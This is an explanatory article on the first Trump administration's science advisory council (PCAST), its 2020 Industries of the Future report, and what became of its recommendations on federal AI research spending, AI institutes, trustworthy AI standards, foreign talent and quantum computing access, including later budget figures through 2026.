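# The First Trump Administration's Science Advisory Council (PCAST) and Its Industries of the Future Report

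## How the council returned in 2019 and who sat on it

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of outside experts that advises the U.S. president on science and technology. Each president sets up a new one. Donald Trump set up his in October 2019, late in his first term. Its main work was a report, *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future*, which it adopted in June 2020. The administration used "Industries of the Future" as a label for a handful of technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum information science, which covers research on computing, communication and sensing that use quantum effects.

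The council is connected to the government through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a permanent office whose staff coordinate research policy across federal agencies. PCAST's members keep their jobs in companies and universities and meet every few months. Kelvin Droegemeier, a University of Oklahoma meteorologist who studied extreme weather, became OSTP director in January 2019 and chaired the council until January 2021. He had previously served 12 years on the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation (NSF).

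PCAST can only make recommendations. It has no research money to give out, as the materials science journal MRS Bulletin (2020) pointed out, and no agency has to do what it proposes. A plan for a new research institute, for example, needs an agency to adopt it and someone to fund it, and any federal funds must come from Congress. The council does have access to the White House and the standing of its members, so most of its influence depends on how much the president's staff want to hear from it.

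### The 33-month gap

In *Trump Reconstitutes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Thomas and Ambrose (2019) counted more than 33 months between the last meeting of Barack Obama's council, in January 2017, and Trump's order reviving it. Obama had announced his council about three months after taking office. Every president since George H. W. Bush, who appointed the first PCAST in 1990, had set one up. Most presidents in the decades before Bush had a similar body, going back to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Dwight Eisenhower created in 1957.

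The council returned late partly because OSTP had only an acting head until Droegemeier arrived, and the OSTP director normally leads the council. In an interview with MRS Bulletin, Alan Hurd, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, credited Droegemeier with bringing it back. The new members first met on November 18, 2019, with about a year of the presidential term left, and Droegemeier planned their work around that limit.

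### What the order provided

Trump re-established the council through Executive Order 13895 on October 22, 2019. The order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2019), made the OSTP director chair and allowed the president to appoint up to 16 other members from outside the federal government. The council was to advise the president on "science, technology, education, and innovation policy" and provide technical information relevant to the economy, workers and national security. It was also to answer requests from the president or the OSTP director and gather ideas from researchers, companies, universities, national laboratories, states and non-profit organizations. It could create standing subcommittees and temporary groups.

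Members would be unpaid apart from travel expenses, the Department of Energy would cover the council's costs, and the council would expire after two years unless the president extended it. Trump also made PCAST the outside advisory committee on federal computing research and the one on nanotechnology, two roles that already existed in law. He did not change the agencies' legal powers or the White House budget office's control over budget proposals.

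Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, noted that Obama's 2010 order had listed energy, the environment and public health among the council's subjects and that Trump's did not. The new council could still take them up, because both orders ended their lists with "other topics". But a council that mostly answers requests will tend to follow its sponsor's interests, and the omissions were a fair guide to the council's later work.

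Droegemeier, a government official, was also the only chair, so no outside member shared control of the agenda. Earlier presidents had chosen a co-chair from the ordinary members, as Thomas noted in *White House Revives Science and Technology Council* (2020).

### What "Industries of the Future" meant

The White House grouped the technologies that interested it under a new name, "Industries of the Future." A February 2019 fact sheet listed four: AI, advanced manufacturing, quantum information science and 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Thomas reported in *PCAST Seeks Quick Ways to Drive 'Industries of the Future'* (2019) that Droegemeier added a fifth, synthetic biology (the engineering of living things for new uses), at the council's first meeting that November. By June 2020 the council had replaced "synthetic biology" with "biotechnology" and "5G" with "advanced communications,"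 both broader terms.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress directed OSTP to define "industries of the future" and to plan for more spending on them. OSTP, by then under Joe Biden, replied in 2022 that the federal government had "no standard definition" and that people mostly used the phrase for lists of emerging technologies. It drew up its own list of thirteen, which included the five from 2020 in some form, along with advanced computing, batteries, cybersecurity, clean technology, agricultural technology, privacy-enhancing technology, nanotechnology and semiconductors. OSTP's working definition was even looser, covering advanced sectors that need research money to grow and that will benefit future prosperity and security.

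These industries were defined so loosely that a target for funding them could easily be met without any new spending. Congress wanted a plan to raise federal research spending on them to $10 billion a year by fiscal 2025. When OSTP added up the programs for which it had figures, the total for fiscal 2020 was already about $11.3 billion. That total included supplemental funding and counted some projects twice, and there was no full inventory of biotechnology spending.

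### The members, and the argument over them

*President Donald J. Trump Announces Appointment of Individuals to Key Administration Posts* (The American Presidency Project, 2019) gives the White House's list of the first seven appointees. Six worked for companies. The only academic was K. Birgitta Whaley, a Berkeley chemist who works on quantum information. More professors followed over the next eight months, so the balance between industry and academia changed.

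| Member | Employer | Sector | Time on the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine Bessant | Bank of America | Industry | From October 2019 |
| Dario Gil | IBM | Industry | October 2019 to mid-2020 |
| Sharon Hrynkow | Cyclo Therapeutics | Industry | From October 2019 |
| H. Fisk Johnson | S. C. Johnson & Son | Industry | From October 2019 |
| A. N. Sreeram | Dow | Industry | From October 2019 |
| Shane Wall | HP | Industry | From October 2019 |
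| K. Birgitta Whaley | University of California, Berkeley | Academic | From October 2019 |
| Shannon Blunt | University of Kansas | Academic | Named November 2019 |
| Dorota Grejner-Brzezinska | Ohio State University | Academic | Named November 2019 |
| Theresa Mayer | Purdue University | Academic | Joined by June 2020 |
| Hussein Tawbi | University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center | Academic | Joined by June 2020 |
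| Daniela Rus | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Academic | From June 30, 2020 |
| Abraham Loeb | Harvard University | Academic | From June 30, 2020 |

The June 2020 report lists six members from industry and five academics. Rus and Loeb took their oaths on the day of the vote, and Gil left soon afterwards for the National Science Board. PCAST's December 2020 minutes, *Summary of the Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020), therefore list five members from industry and seven academics. In *White House Announces PCAST Members*, Taylor (2026) counts 15 members over the whole term, including eight university scientists. The total of 15 is two more than the table lists. Droegemeier had told the June meeting that he expected three more members, which may explain the difference.

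The new council drew immediate criticism. Eos ran its story under a headline about industry leaders dominating the council. The main critic in the story was John Holdren, who was not a neutral judge because he had been Obama's OSTP director and had helped lead Obama's council. Holdren saw minimal representation from universities and none from civil society. He also named three "handicaps" that Obama's council had not faced: the late start, a president with little apparent interest in what scientists had to say, and the absence of climate change from the agenda. He added that Obama's council had finished nearly 40 studies. He still called Droegemeier "a strong leader" and hoped that the remaining appointments would bring more variety.

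Other scientists disagreed about how much the balance mattered. Hurd told MRS Bulletin that most basic research comes from universities and national laboratories, and he feared that the council's few academics would go unheard. David Norton, a materials scientist at the University of Florida, did not see academia and industry as competitors. His view has some merit, because "industry" is a crude label for this group. Gil, Sreeram, Hrynkow and Johnson all held doctorates in science or engineering, and Hrynkow had spent much of her career at the State Department and the National Institutes of Health.

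On the day of the first appointments, OSTP told Thomas and Ambrose that the next group would include "several" academic researchers, once they were cleared. Three weeks later the White House named Blunt, a radar engineer, and Grejner-Brzezinska, an expert in satellite navigation. In a statement quoted in Brugger's *Trump adds academics to industry-stacked science panel* (2019), Droegemeier said the additions came "as promised" and that another "tranche" of members was still awaiting clearance.

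He kept his word, as the December figures show. But the new professors joined rather late for the June 2020 report. Mayer and Tawbi attended the February meeting only as nominees, and Rus and Loeb became members about four hours before the vote. Company executives chaired all three subcommittees that presented the recommendations. Holdren's point about civil society remained true to the end because, by Taylor's count, everyone who served came from a university or private industry.

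### How the report came together

At the first meeting, Droegemeier told the members to make "actionable" recommendations rather than produce detailed studies as earlier councils had. He gave them three subjects: the Industries of the Future, the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the role of federal laboratories in the country's research. Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff, wanted a five-year plan that included a one-year plan with tangible results. According to Thomas, Liddell told them, "Don't reinvent the wheel for the five year vision." The members were to speed up what the administration was already doing, such as the American AI Initiative, the federal AI strategy that Trump had launched that February.

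Droegemeier thought American research was slow and bureaucratic. He suggested a new framework in which government, companies, universities and non-profits would work together, which he called "an experiment at scale". Chris Fall, who ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science, cautioned that the department's laboratories already had broad legal authority to form such partnerships. They lacked a push from senior leaders, and contracting staff and lawyers with time to work out unusual arrangements.

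The members split into three subcommittees. Gil, who had led IBM's research groups in AI and quantum computing, chaired the subcommittee on the Industries of the Future, and Bessant chaired the one on the workforce. The minutes of the February meeting, PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020), list Blunt as chair of the subcommittee on laboratories, but Sreeram was chair by June.

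In February 2020 the council's ideas were still changing. Gil's group was planning two reports, one on what companies and universities could contribute to AI and quantum research and another on how advances in each of the five industries might help the others. Blunt's group suggested a "National Energy Act" to support commercial fusion, as well as new national laboratories for manufacturing and for biotechnology. The June recommendations included neither laboratory, but they named manufacturing and biotechnology as possible themes for the multi-sector institutes that the council proposed instead.

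On February 4 the council held a joint meeting with the National Science Board, the first in either body's history. Ellen Ochoa, then the board's vice chair, explained that the board knew universities and federal agencies well, while PCAST brought industry's view and could, through OSTP, call in departments that do little research, such as Education and Labor. Board members also served as liaisons to each subcommittee, which gave the drafting more academic input than the membership list suggests. Research staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded center, did much of the support work.

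The council adopted the report by unanimous voice vote on June 30, 2020, at the end of a Zoom meeting. Nobody had asked to speak during the public comment period. Drafting had taken a little over seven months. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Droegemeier promised, "This is not a report that is going to sit on a shelf."

OSTP chose the subject, Liddell asked for an extension of existing policy, and nobody invited the members to question whether these five industries were the right ones. They were advising on how to carry out a policy, which limited the independence of their advice. At the close of the June discussion, Droegemeier remarked that the ideas were consistent with "the messaging of the President and his Administration", according to PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020) for that day. None of this makes the recommendations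 wrong, and some of them asked for far more money than the White House had proposed.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 arrived while the subcommittees were drafting their advice but had little effect on it. At the June meeting, members brought it up mainly as a reason to move faster on what was already in the draft. Gil said that AI could help screen drug candidates, and Hrynkow said that displaced workers would need the retraining boards her subcommittee was proposing. The minutes contain no recommendation on testing, treatment or controlling the spread of the virus. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, reported to the council on two OSTP-led partnerships: a consortium that gave researchers time on supercomputers and a machine-readable collection of more than 167,000 scholarly articles.

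In 2020 some of Obama's former advisers, including Holdren, published recommendations on the pandemic under the name OPCAST. The group had no official standing.

### The council of 2026

Trump revived PCAST much sooner in his second term, signing Executive Order 14177 within days of taking office in January 2025. He did not appoint members until March 25, 2026, when the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13 people. Seven came from computing and internet companies: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Bob Mumgaard runs a nuclear fusion company, and Jacob DeWitte runs a fission company. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist, Fred Ehrsam co-founded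 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and David Friedberg used to head an agricultural technology company. The thirteenth member was John Martinis. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Kratsios, who had become OSTP director, would co-chair the council, which could grow to 24 members.

Critics of the 2019 appointments might prefer them to those made in 2026. Taylor observed that earlier presidents of both parties had mixed academics with people who ran research inside companies. The first Trump council fitted that pattern, and only two chief executives served on it. None of its members returned in 2026, when nearly all of the 13 appointees were current or former chief executives of technology companies. The only university scientist among them was Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The appointees also included Huang of Nvidia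 and Su of AMD, whose companies both design chips used for AI, so federal AI policy directly affects their businesses.

The new council was also slow to start work. In 2019 the members met 27 days after Trump signed the order. AIP's *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) still listed the new council's first meeting as upcoming, more than 21 months after Executive Order 14177.

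## The American AI Initiative and the plan to raise AI research spending tenfold

The federal government already had an AI strategy when PCAST began drafting. Trump had launched it on February 11, 2019, with Executive Order 13859, which appears in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order created the American AI Initiative and gave it five principles:

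- drive technical breakthroughs in AI across government, industry and universities
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and using AI safely
- train workers to develop and apply AI
- build public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy
- open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology from rival countries

Most of the order assigns tasks to agencies, many with deadlines. The White House budget office had 90 days to start asking the public which federal datasets needed better access or quality, and 180 days to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 180 days to plan the government's part in setting technical standards. Six agencies, including the Departments of Energy and Defense, were to favor AI work when giving out time on their supercomputers.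 Agencies that paid for fellowships were to consider AI a priority and prefer American citizens where the law allowed.

Trump was much less specific about research funding. He told agencies to treat AI as a priority and to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization". Critics correctly objected that the order brought no new money. Trump named no sum and made everything subject to what Congress appropriated. A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, but he can say how much he intends to request. An agency could comply by moving money from other research or by describing more of its existing work as AI.

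The order did make agencies count their AI spending and report their AI plans every year through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. As a result, NITRD created a budget category for AI, and most of what is known about federal AI spending since then comes from NITRD's figures.

### Recommendation 1.1

In its June 2020 report, PCAST said it meant to strengthen existing federal actions on AI, including the American AI Initiative. PCAST's slides for that month's meeting, *Enhancing Multi-Sector Engagement in IotF Research and Innovation* (2020), list Grejner-Brzezinska, Sreeram, Tawbi and Whaley as the other members of Gil's subcommittee, which wrote the AI chapter. Kratsios and Lynne Parker of OSTP, who both worked on the administration's AI policy, advised the subcommittee. It concentrated on funding,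 which the order had left out.

PCAST's Recommendation 1.1 was to raise non-defense AI research spending from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $10 billion in fiscal 2030. Spending would reach $2 billion in 2022 and then grow by another $2 billion every two years. The Trump administration already planned to double non-defense AI spending by fiscal 2022, and PCAST proposed the later increases. The figures exclude military research, such as the AI work that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded for decades.

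A tenfold rise in ten years averages about 26% a year. Growth would be about 41% a year until 2024 and would slow to about 12% a year by the end. If spending rose evenly between the listed years, the ten budgets from 2021 to 2030 would total about $55 billion.

*PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur 'Industries of the Future'* (Schwarber, 2020) summarizes several technical problems the money would help address. PCAST wanted AI that could learn from less data and reason about cause and effect, better engineering methods for large AI applications, and new hardware to follow the graphics processors that run most AI. It also wanted basic research on security, privacy, ethics and data management. Companies had commercial reasons to pay for some of this themselves, particularly the hardware. The case for federal money is stronger for security and privacy research, because everyone benefits from it and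 no single company can charge for those benefits.

The report's figures for industry spending are inconsistent. On one page, PCAST estimated that American companies would spend more than $100 billion a year on AI research. On the next, it gave $100 billion as the total for 2020 to 2025, or roughly $20 billion a year. Federal spending of $2 billion in 2022 would equal about a tenth of industry's spending on the lower estimate and at most 2% on the higher one. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether $10 billion a year would make much difference to the field.

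By 2026 the largest technology companies were each spending far more than $10 billion a year on data centers and equipment. This capital spending, mostly on buildings and chips, does not measure how much research they do, but it does mean that a federal program of the size PCAST wanted could not compete with them on computing power.

### How agencies count AI research

As the outside advisory committee on federal computing research, PCAST also had to review NITRD. It finished its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program Review* (2021) in January, the last month of Trump's term. PCAST judged the program very effective and presented its AI work as a model for coordinating the other Industries of the Future.

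The spending figures call for caution because, according to the review, NITRD has no research budget of its own. Each agency pays for computing research out of its regular appropriations and decides for itself which projects belong to the program. A coordinating office, which had a staff of 15 in 2020, compiles the agencies' figures.

NITRD calculates AI spending by adding two amounts. "Core" spending covers projects that are mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. "Crosscut" spending is the AI portion of work that agencies report under other headings, such as robotics or data analysis. This portion has to be estimated, and the estimates can be rough. The latest figures are in the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from the National Science and Technology Council, a group of senior officials that coordinates science policy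 across agencies. In them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) attributes 40.3% of its large-scale data research and 37.7% of its research on how people interact with computers to AI. Neither share changes between 2024, 2025 and the request for 2026.

NIH has probably used a fixed formula to calculate its AI spending. If so, the reported amount rises and falls with its computing budget, regardless of what its researchers are doing. The crosscut estimates for NIH came to $980 million in 2024, nearly a third of the non-defense AI spending that agencies reported that year.

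PCAST also noted that when NITRD creates a new category, as it had done for AI, spending that was moved from older categories can look like growth. The council suggested that NITRD consider showing each year which lines of work were new and which came from earlier categories.

### What Congress asked for

Congress set its own spending goals in Section 9412 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The section, titled the Industries of the Future Act of 2020, shares its name with a Senate bill, S. 3191, and with the Senate Commerce Committee's report on that bill, *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020). Congress asked OSTP for plans to spend $10 billion a year across all the Industries of the Future by fiscal 2025 and to double federal spending on AI and quantum information science by fiscal 2022. PCAST's target was more ambitious because its $10 billion was for non-defense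 AI alone, though its deadline was later, in 2030.

OSTP sent Congress an interim reply in May 2021 and a full one in 2022. Congress had passed the fiscal 2022 budget before the full reply, so a plan to double spending by that year was no longer of much use. OSTP instead supplied a table of spending, shown here in millions of dollars with a line added for AI and quantum combined.

| | 2019 actual | 2020 actual | 2021 estimate | 2022 budget |
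|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-defense AI | 1,115 | 1,437 | 1,539 | 1,670 |
| Quantum information science | 449 | 672 | 793 | 877 |
| AI and quantum together | 1,564 | 2,109 | 2,332 | 2,547 |
| All NITRD computing research, including AI | 6,472 | 7,153 | 7,233 | 7,777 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,858 | 3,465 | 5,076 | 1,975 |
| Total (computing, quantum and nanotechnology) | 8,779 | 11,290 | 13,102 | 10,629 |

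Between 2019 and the 2022 budget, quantum spending nearly doubled and AI spending rose by half. Combined spending grew by 63%, about $580 million short of doubling. OSTP fairly called this growth "well above the norm" for research. It also presented the growth as evidence of the priority Biden gave these fields, but more than half of it came in fiscal 2020, when Trump was president.

The totals pass the $10 billion goal in every year from 2020, partly because of supplemental funding and double counting. The supplements were emergency money for the pandemic, which explains why the nanotechnology figures were unusually high in 2020 and 2021. The 2022 total includes no supplements, but a microelectronics project, for example, could still be counted in full under both computing and nanotechnology. OSTP did not estimate the overlap, and an overlap above $629 million would bring the 2022 total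 below $10 billion. NITRD's members also include defense agencies, although Congress had asked about civilian research.

The table also suggests that PCAST's starting point was too low. Agencies spent $1.44 billion on non-defense AI research in 2020, compared with the $1 billion from which the council planned its tenfold increase. PCAST was writing before the fiscal year ended and may have relied on the administration's budget request. From actual 2020 spending, reaching $10 billion by 2030 would require a sevenfold increase, or growth of about 21% a year.

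The same defense law contains the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which put much of what Trump had begun by executive order into law, so a later president could not revoke it without Congress. The act directs the main civilian research agencies to support AI research, as the House Science Committee noted in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). It also authorizes the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university-led centers, and requires agencies to keep reporting their AI spending, including spending on the institutes.

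### Spending against the target

By 2024, federal spending on AI research was closer to PCAST's schedule than the doubtful accounting of 2022 might suggest. The National Science and Technology Council put total AI research spending at $3.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025. Without the Defense Department and DARPA, the totals are about $3.1 billion and $3.3 billion. These still include $60 million in 2024 and about $86 million in 2025 from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

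| Fiscal year | PCAST's target | Reported non-defense AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion | $1.4 billion (actual) |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1.7 billion (president's budget) |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) |
| 2026 | $6 billion | $2.2 billion (president's request) |
| 2028 | $8 billion | |
| 2030 | $10 billion | |

Reported spending more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, growing by about 21% a year. Some of that growth may come from a change in how agencies counted AI spending. OSTP's 2022 table does not break AI spending down by agency, so it doesn't show how much of the later total, including NIH's $980 million of crosscut estimates, agencies were already counting in 2020.

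Trump's second administration requested about $2.2 billion for fiscal 2026, a third less than the year before and little more than a third of PCAST's target. NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) accounted for more than three-quarters of the cut. The National Science and Technology Council gave two main explanations for the lower computing figures: agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas, and they were looking for savings. The first is partly true but hardly accounts for a fall of this size.

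Yet the administration had presented the same budget as protecting AI. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that it would cut NSF by 55.8% overall while holding AI and quantum funding at the previous year's level. NSF reported $636 million for AI in 2024 and requested $655 million for 2026. In the NITRD figures, NSF's AI spending falls from $825 million to $517 million between the same two years. The two official counts differ because NSF's internal count covers programs labeled as AI, which the administration protected, while NITRD also includes the AI portion of other computing research, which the administration wanted to cut heavily.

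Congress rejected most of the cuts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that lawmakers largely preserved core research funding when they completed the 2026 appropriations in January. NSF received $8.75 billion, 3% less than in 2025. If AI kept roughly its share of agency budgets, non-defense AI spending in 2026 would be near the 2025 level of $3.3 billion, a little over half of what PCAST had planned.

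That may be too generous, because agencies have not spent all their money on schedule. In July 2026, members of the House Science Committee asked Kratsios, by then OSTP director, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. He replied that he did not know the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

The latest NITRD figures stop at the 2026 request, so figures for 2027 have to come from individual agencies. The administration again requested $655 million for AI at NSF, whose total budget it wanted to cut to $4 billion. With that budget, NSF expected to fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. NIST's AI funding would grow from $56 million to $73 million. Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the request also included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers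 and a 10% cut to non-defense research. NITRD could classify much of the supercomputer money as computing infrastructure rather than AI research.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest recent sum is for the Genesis Mission, a program Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI in scientific research. Its director, Gil, chaired the PCAST subcommittee behind the tenfold plan and is now an under secretary at the Department of Energy. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, which seems close to the $6 billion PCAST wanted for that year.

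The two figures measure different things. The White House did not say over what period agencies would spend the $5 billion, and the total included defense agencies and counted datasets and research facilities as well as grants. AIP reported that the Defense Department alone planned to commit more than $1.5 billion over more than one fiscal year, while research awards from the Department of Energy's budget came to just over $250 million. Companies and other partners offered another $800 million or more, some of it in kind. Google's share was $40 million in cloud credits and use of its AI models.

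It is also unclear how much of the federal money is new. Kratsios told the House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

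## Proposals for AI institutes, trustworthy AI and quantum computers

The tenfold increase was the first of 21 recommendations that Gil presented in June 2020. The others included an AI institute in every state, a "maturity model" for trustworthy AI, an effort to attract foreign researchers, and national facilities where scientists could use quantum computers. Of these four, PCAST put a price only on the institutes ($1 billion) and the quantum facilities ($500 million), both over five years.

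### An AI institute in every state

Each of the National AI Research Institutes has a theme, such as weather forecasting or AI in classrooms. NSF was already preparing the program with other agencies and offered up to $20 million per institute over five years. PCAST wanted an institute in every state, which would cost up to $1 billion at that rate. On its slides, PCAST presented the expansion of NSF's centers as part of a broader plan for "National AI Testbeds", in which companies would pledge money for computing infrastructure and agencies such as NIST and NIH would prepare large datasets for AI research.

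NSF announced the first seven institutes in August 2020, so soon after the vote that PCAST can't be credited with them. NSF had 18 institutes by April 2022 and has added 11 since.

| Year | New institutes | Running total | States leading one for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 7 | California, Colorado, Illinois, Massachusetts, Oklahoma, Texas |
| 2021 | 11 | 18 | Georgia, Iowa, North Carolina, Ohio, Washington |
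| 2023 | 7 | 25 | Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania |
| 2024 | 2 | 27 | None |
| 2025 | 2 | 29 | Rhode Island |

*NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* (Griffin, 2026) also gives a total of 29 but describes all five institutes in the 2025 round as new. NSF called them "new and continuing", and three were renewals. One of the three, the University of Colorado's institute for student-AI teaming, belonged to the 2020 group and was entering what NSF called its "next phase". The total of 29 counts every institute launched, even if its first grant has ended.

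PCAST got more than half the institutes it wanted, but they are in only 16 states. Illinois has the lead institution for four, and California, Georgia and New York for three each. NSF chooses institutes by competition and never adopted a rule of one per state. It committed $140 million to the seven institutes of 2023, or $20 million each, the amount PCAST had proposed.

Sreeram told the June meeting that American innovation hubs were concentrated on the coasts, which was a reason to spread the money. But a fixed quota would have obliged NSF to fund weaker proposals from some states and reject stronger ones from others. Many institutes also work far beyond their home states. The partners listed in NSF's *National AI Research Institutes* (2023) include the New York Power Authority and the Texas Department of Transportation.

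In 2026 NSF started a separate program with a more regional design, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. NSF plans to spend $100 million on the hubs, which would give researchers access to computing power, data and other AI resources. The hubs may help universities that have no institute, but they mainly provide infrastructure and would not replace a five-year research program.

### Trustworthy AI and the maturity model

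PCAST wanted NIST to lead other agencies and companies in building a maturity model for AI. A maturity model is a scale for judging how well an organization does something. The best-known example, from Carnegie Mellon University, rates software developers on five levels, from improvised work to measured and steadily improving work. According to the June minutes, the one for AI would cover technology assessment, regulation and standards for fairness, explainability, security, reproducibility and transparency. Gil's slides gave no cost or deadline.

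The slides also called for industry to become "an active stakeholder in the creation of precision regulation". Precision regulation means writing rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the whole technology, with stricter rules for riskier uses. A program that helps decide who gets a loan would face more requirements than one that recommends films. Regulators need to hear from companies, which know their own systems best, but the slides gave no similar role to consumer groups or to people affected by AI decisions.

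NIST published something related in January 2023, the AI Risk Management Framework. It is a voluntary guide that sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and set policies for them.
- **Map:** work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system for those harms.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

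The framework shares most of PCAST's list of qualities, including fairness, security, explainability and transparency. However, it isn't regulation, and it has no maturity levels, so a company cannot use it to show that it has reached, say, level three of five. PCAST has only a weak claim to have inspired it, because NIST developed it on Congress's instructions under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed that law six months after PCAST's report, but Trump's 2019 order had already asked NIST to plan for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems.

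The second Trump administration kept the framework but, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction is in some tension with PCAST's 2020 report, which listed fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to test AI models for national security risks, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons.

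The AI risks PCAST considered were biased decisions, unreliable results, insecure systems and loss of privacy, which were real problems in 2020 and still are. It did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI or use it to cause a catastrophe. At the June meeting, members came closest to the subject when they discussed ethics training for scientists. Loeb mentioned phone tracking during the pandemic and asked whether computers should manage life-and-death medical decisions.

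The omission was normal for government advice at the time. In 2016 Obama's White House had considered the prospect of AI far more capable than people and concluded that this prospect should have little influence on current policy. Still, researchers had been publishing on loss of control for years, and PCAST was planning for a decade of rapidly growing AI research. It could easily have added a sentence asking NSF to fund some work on the problem.

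### Attracting foreign researchers

PCAST recommended that the United States "attract and retain the best global talent" in both AI and quantum information science. This made sense because students on temporary visas were earning more than half of the country's doctorates in computer science, and a graduate who cannot get a work visa usually has to leave.

Gil's slides contain 18 recommendations on AI and quantum research, and only the two on talent have no further detail. Those two give no agency a task and include no budget. Visas were the obvious place to start, but the council proposed no visa measure, and the administration was restricting visas at the time.

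On June 22, 2020, eight days before the council voted, Trump suspended the entry of many foreign workers until the end of the year. His proclamation covered new H-1B visas, which companies and universities use to hire skilled foreigners, and L-1 visas, which companies use to transfer their staff from abroad. It also covered seasonal workers and some exchange visitors. Trump argued that these workers would compete with Americans who had lost their jobs in the pandemic.

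The suspension had a limited effect on research because it did not apply to people who were already in the country or held a valid visa, and it left out student visas and the exchange visas that universities use for visiting scholars. It was a bigger problem for an AI company trying to hire an engineer from Bangalore. Trump later extended the suspension to March 2021, when Biden let it lapse.

PCAST's members approved two recommendations on foreign talent without mentioning the proclamation, which was then keeping some of that talent out. An agency probably could not have acted on the recommendations. PCAST could not have changed the proclamation, and immigration was outside OSTP's control, but the members were there to give advice.

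Second-term policy has followed a similar pattern. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. His June 2026 order on quantum technology, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), has a long workforce section that concentrates on federal pay, apprenticeships and training for Americans and contains no visa measure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told the State and Commerce departments to promote "the flow of people and ideas" among friendly countries but left them to decide how.

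### Quantum computers for researchers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1 and can be linked so that the state of one depends on the others. For certain problems, such as simulating molecules, a large and reliable quantum computer should need far fewer steps than any ordinary computer. In 2020 the available quantum computers were small and made frequent errors, and companies owned most of the leading ones.

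PCAST proposed that companies build quantum computers, at an expected cost to them of about $2 billion, and at least double the machines' performance every year. The federal government would spend $100 million a year for five years on National Quantum Computing User Facilities, which would give scientists at universities and national laboratories access to the computers. Gil compared the plan to the early days of supercomputing, when the national laboratories bought machines from industry and shared them with researchers.

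Congress authorized a smaller program in August 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy Quantum User Expansion for Science and Technology program*, or QUEST, the department must give researchers in the United States access to American quantum computers through a merit-based competition. The authorized amounts start at $30 million for fiscal 2023 and rise by 5% a year to about $36.5 million for 2027, for a total of about $166 million, a third of what PCAST proposed. Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The department could comply by buying or arranging access, without creating a new facility.

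Some of that access already existed. Quantum Zeitgeist's *ORNL Hosts Sixth Annual Quantum Computing User Forum* dates the user program at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to 2017, three years before PCAST's proposal. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Quantum Computing User Program (QCUP) Access* explains that the laboratory buys subscriptions from vendors so that researchers whose projects it approves can use the vendors' quantum computers online. IBM and Quantinuum are among the vendors. NERSC, the supercomputing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, runs a similar program and in 2026 invited proposals for six-month projects on IBM's processors.

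The department spent much more on research. The Quantum Insider's *DOE Announces $625 Million to Advance National Quantum Information Science Research Centers* (2025) describes awards of up to five years for centers led by national laboratories, with $125 million from the fiscal 2025 budget. That is more per year than PCAST wanted for user facilities. But the centers study problems such as error correction and software, and their main purpose is not to give outside scientists time on a machine.

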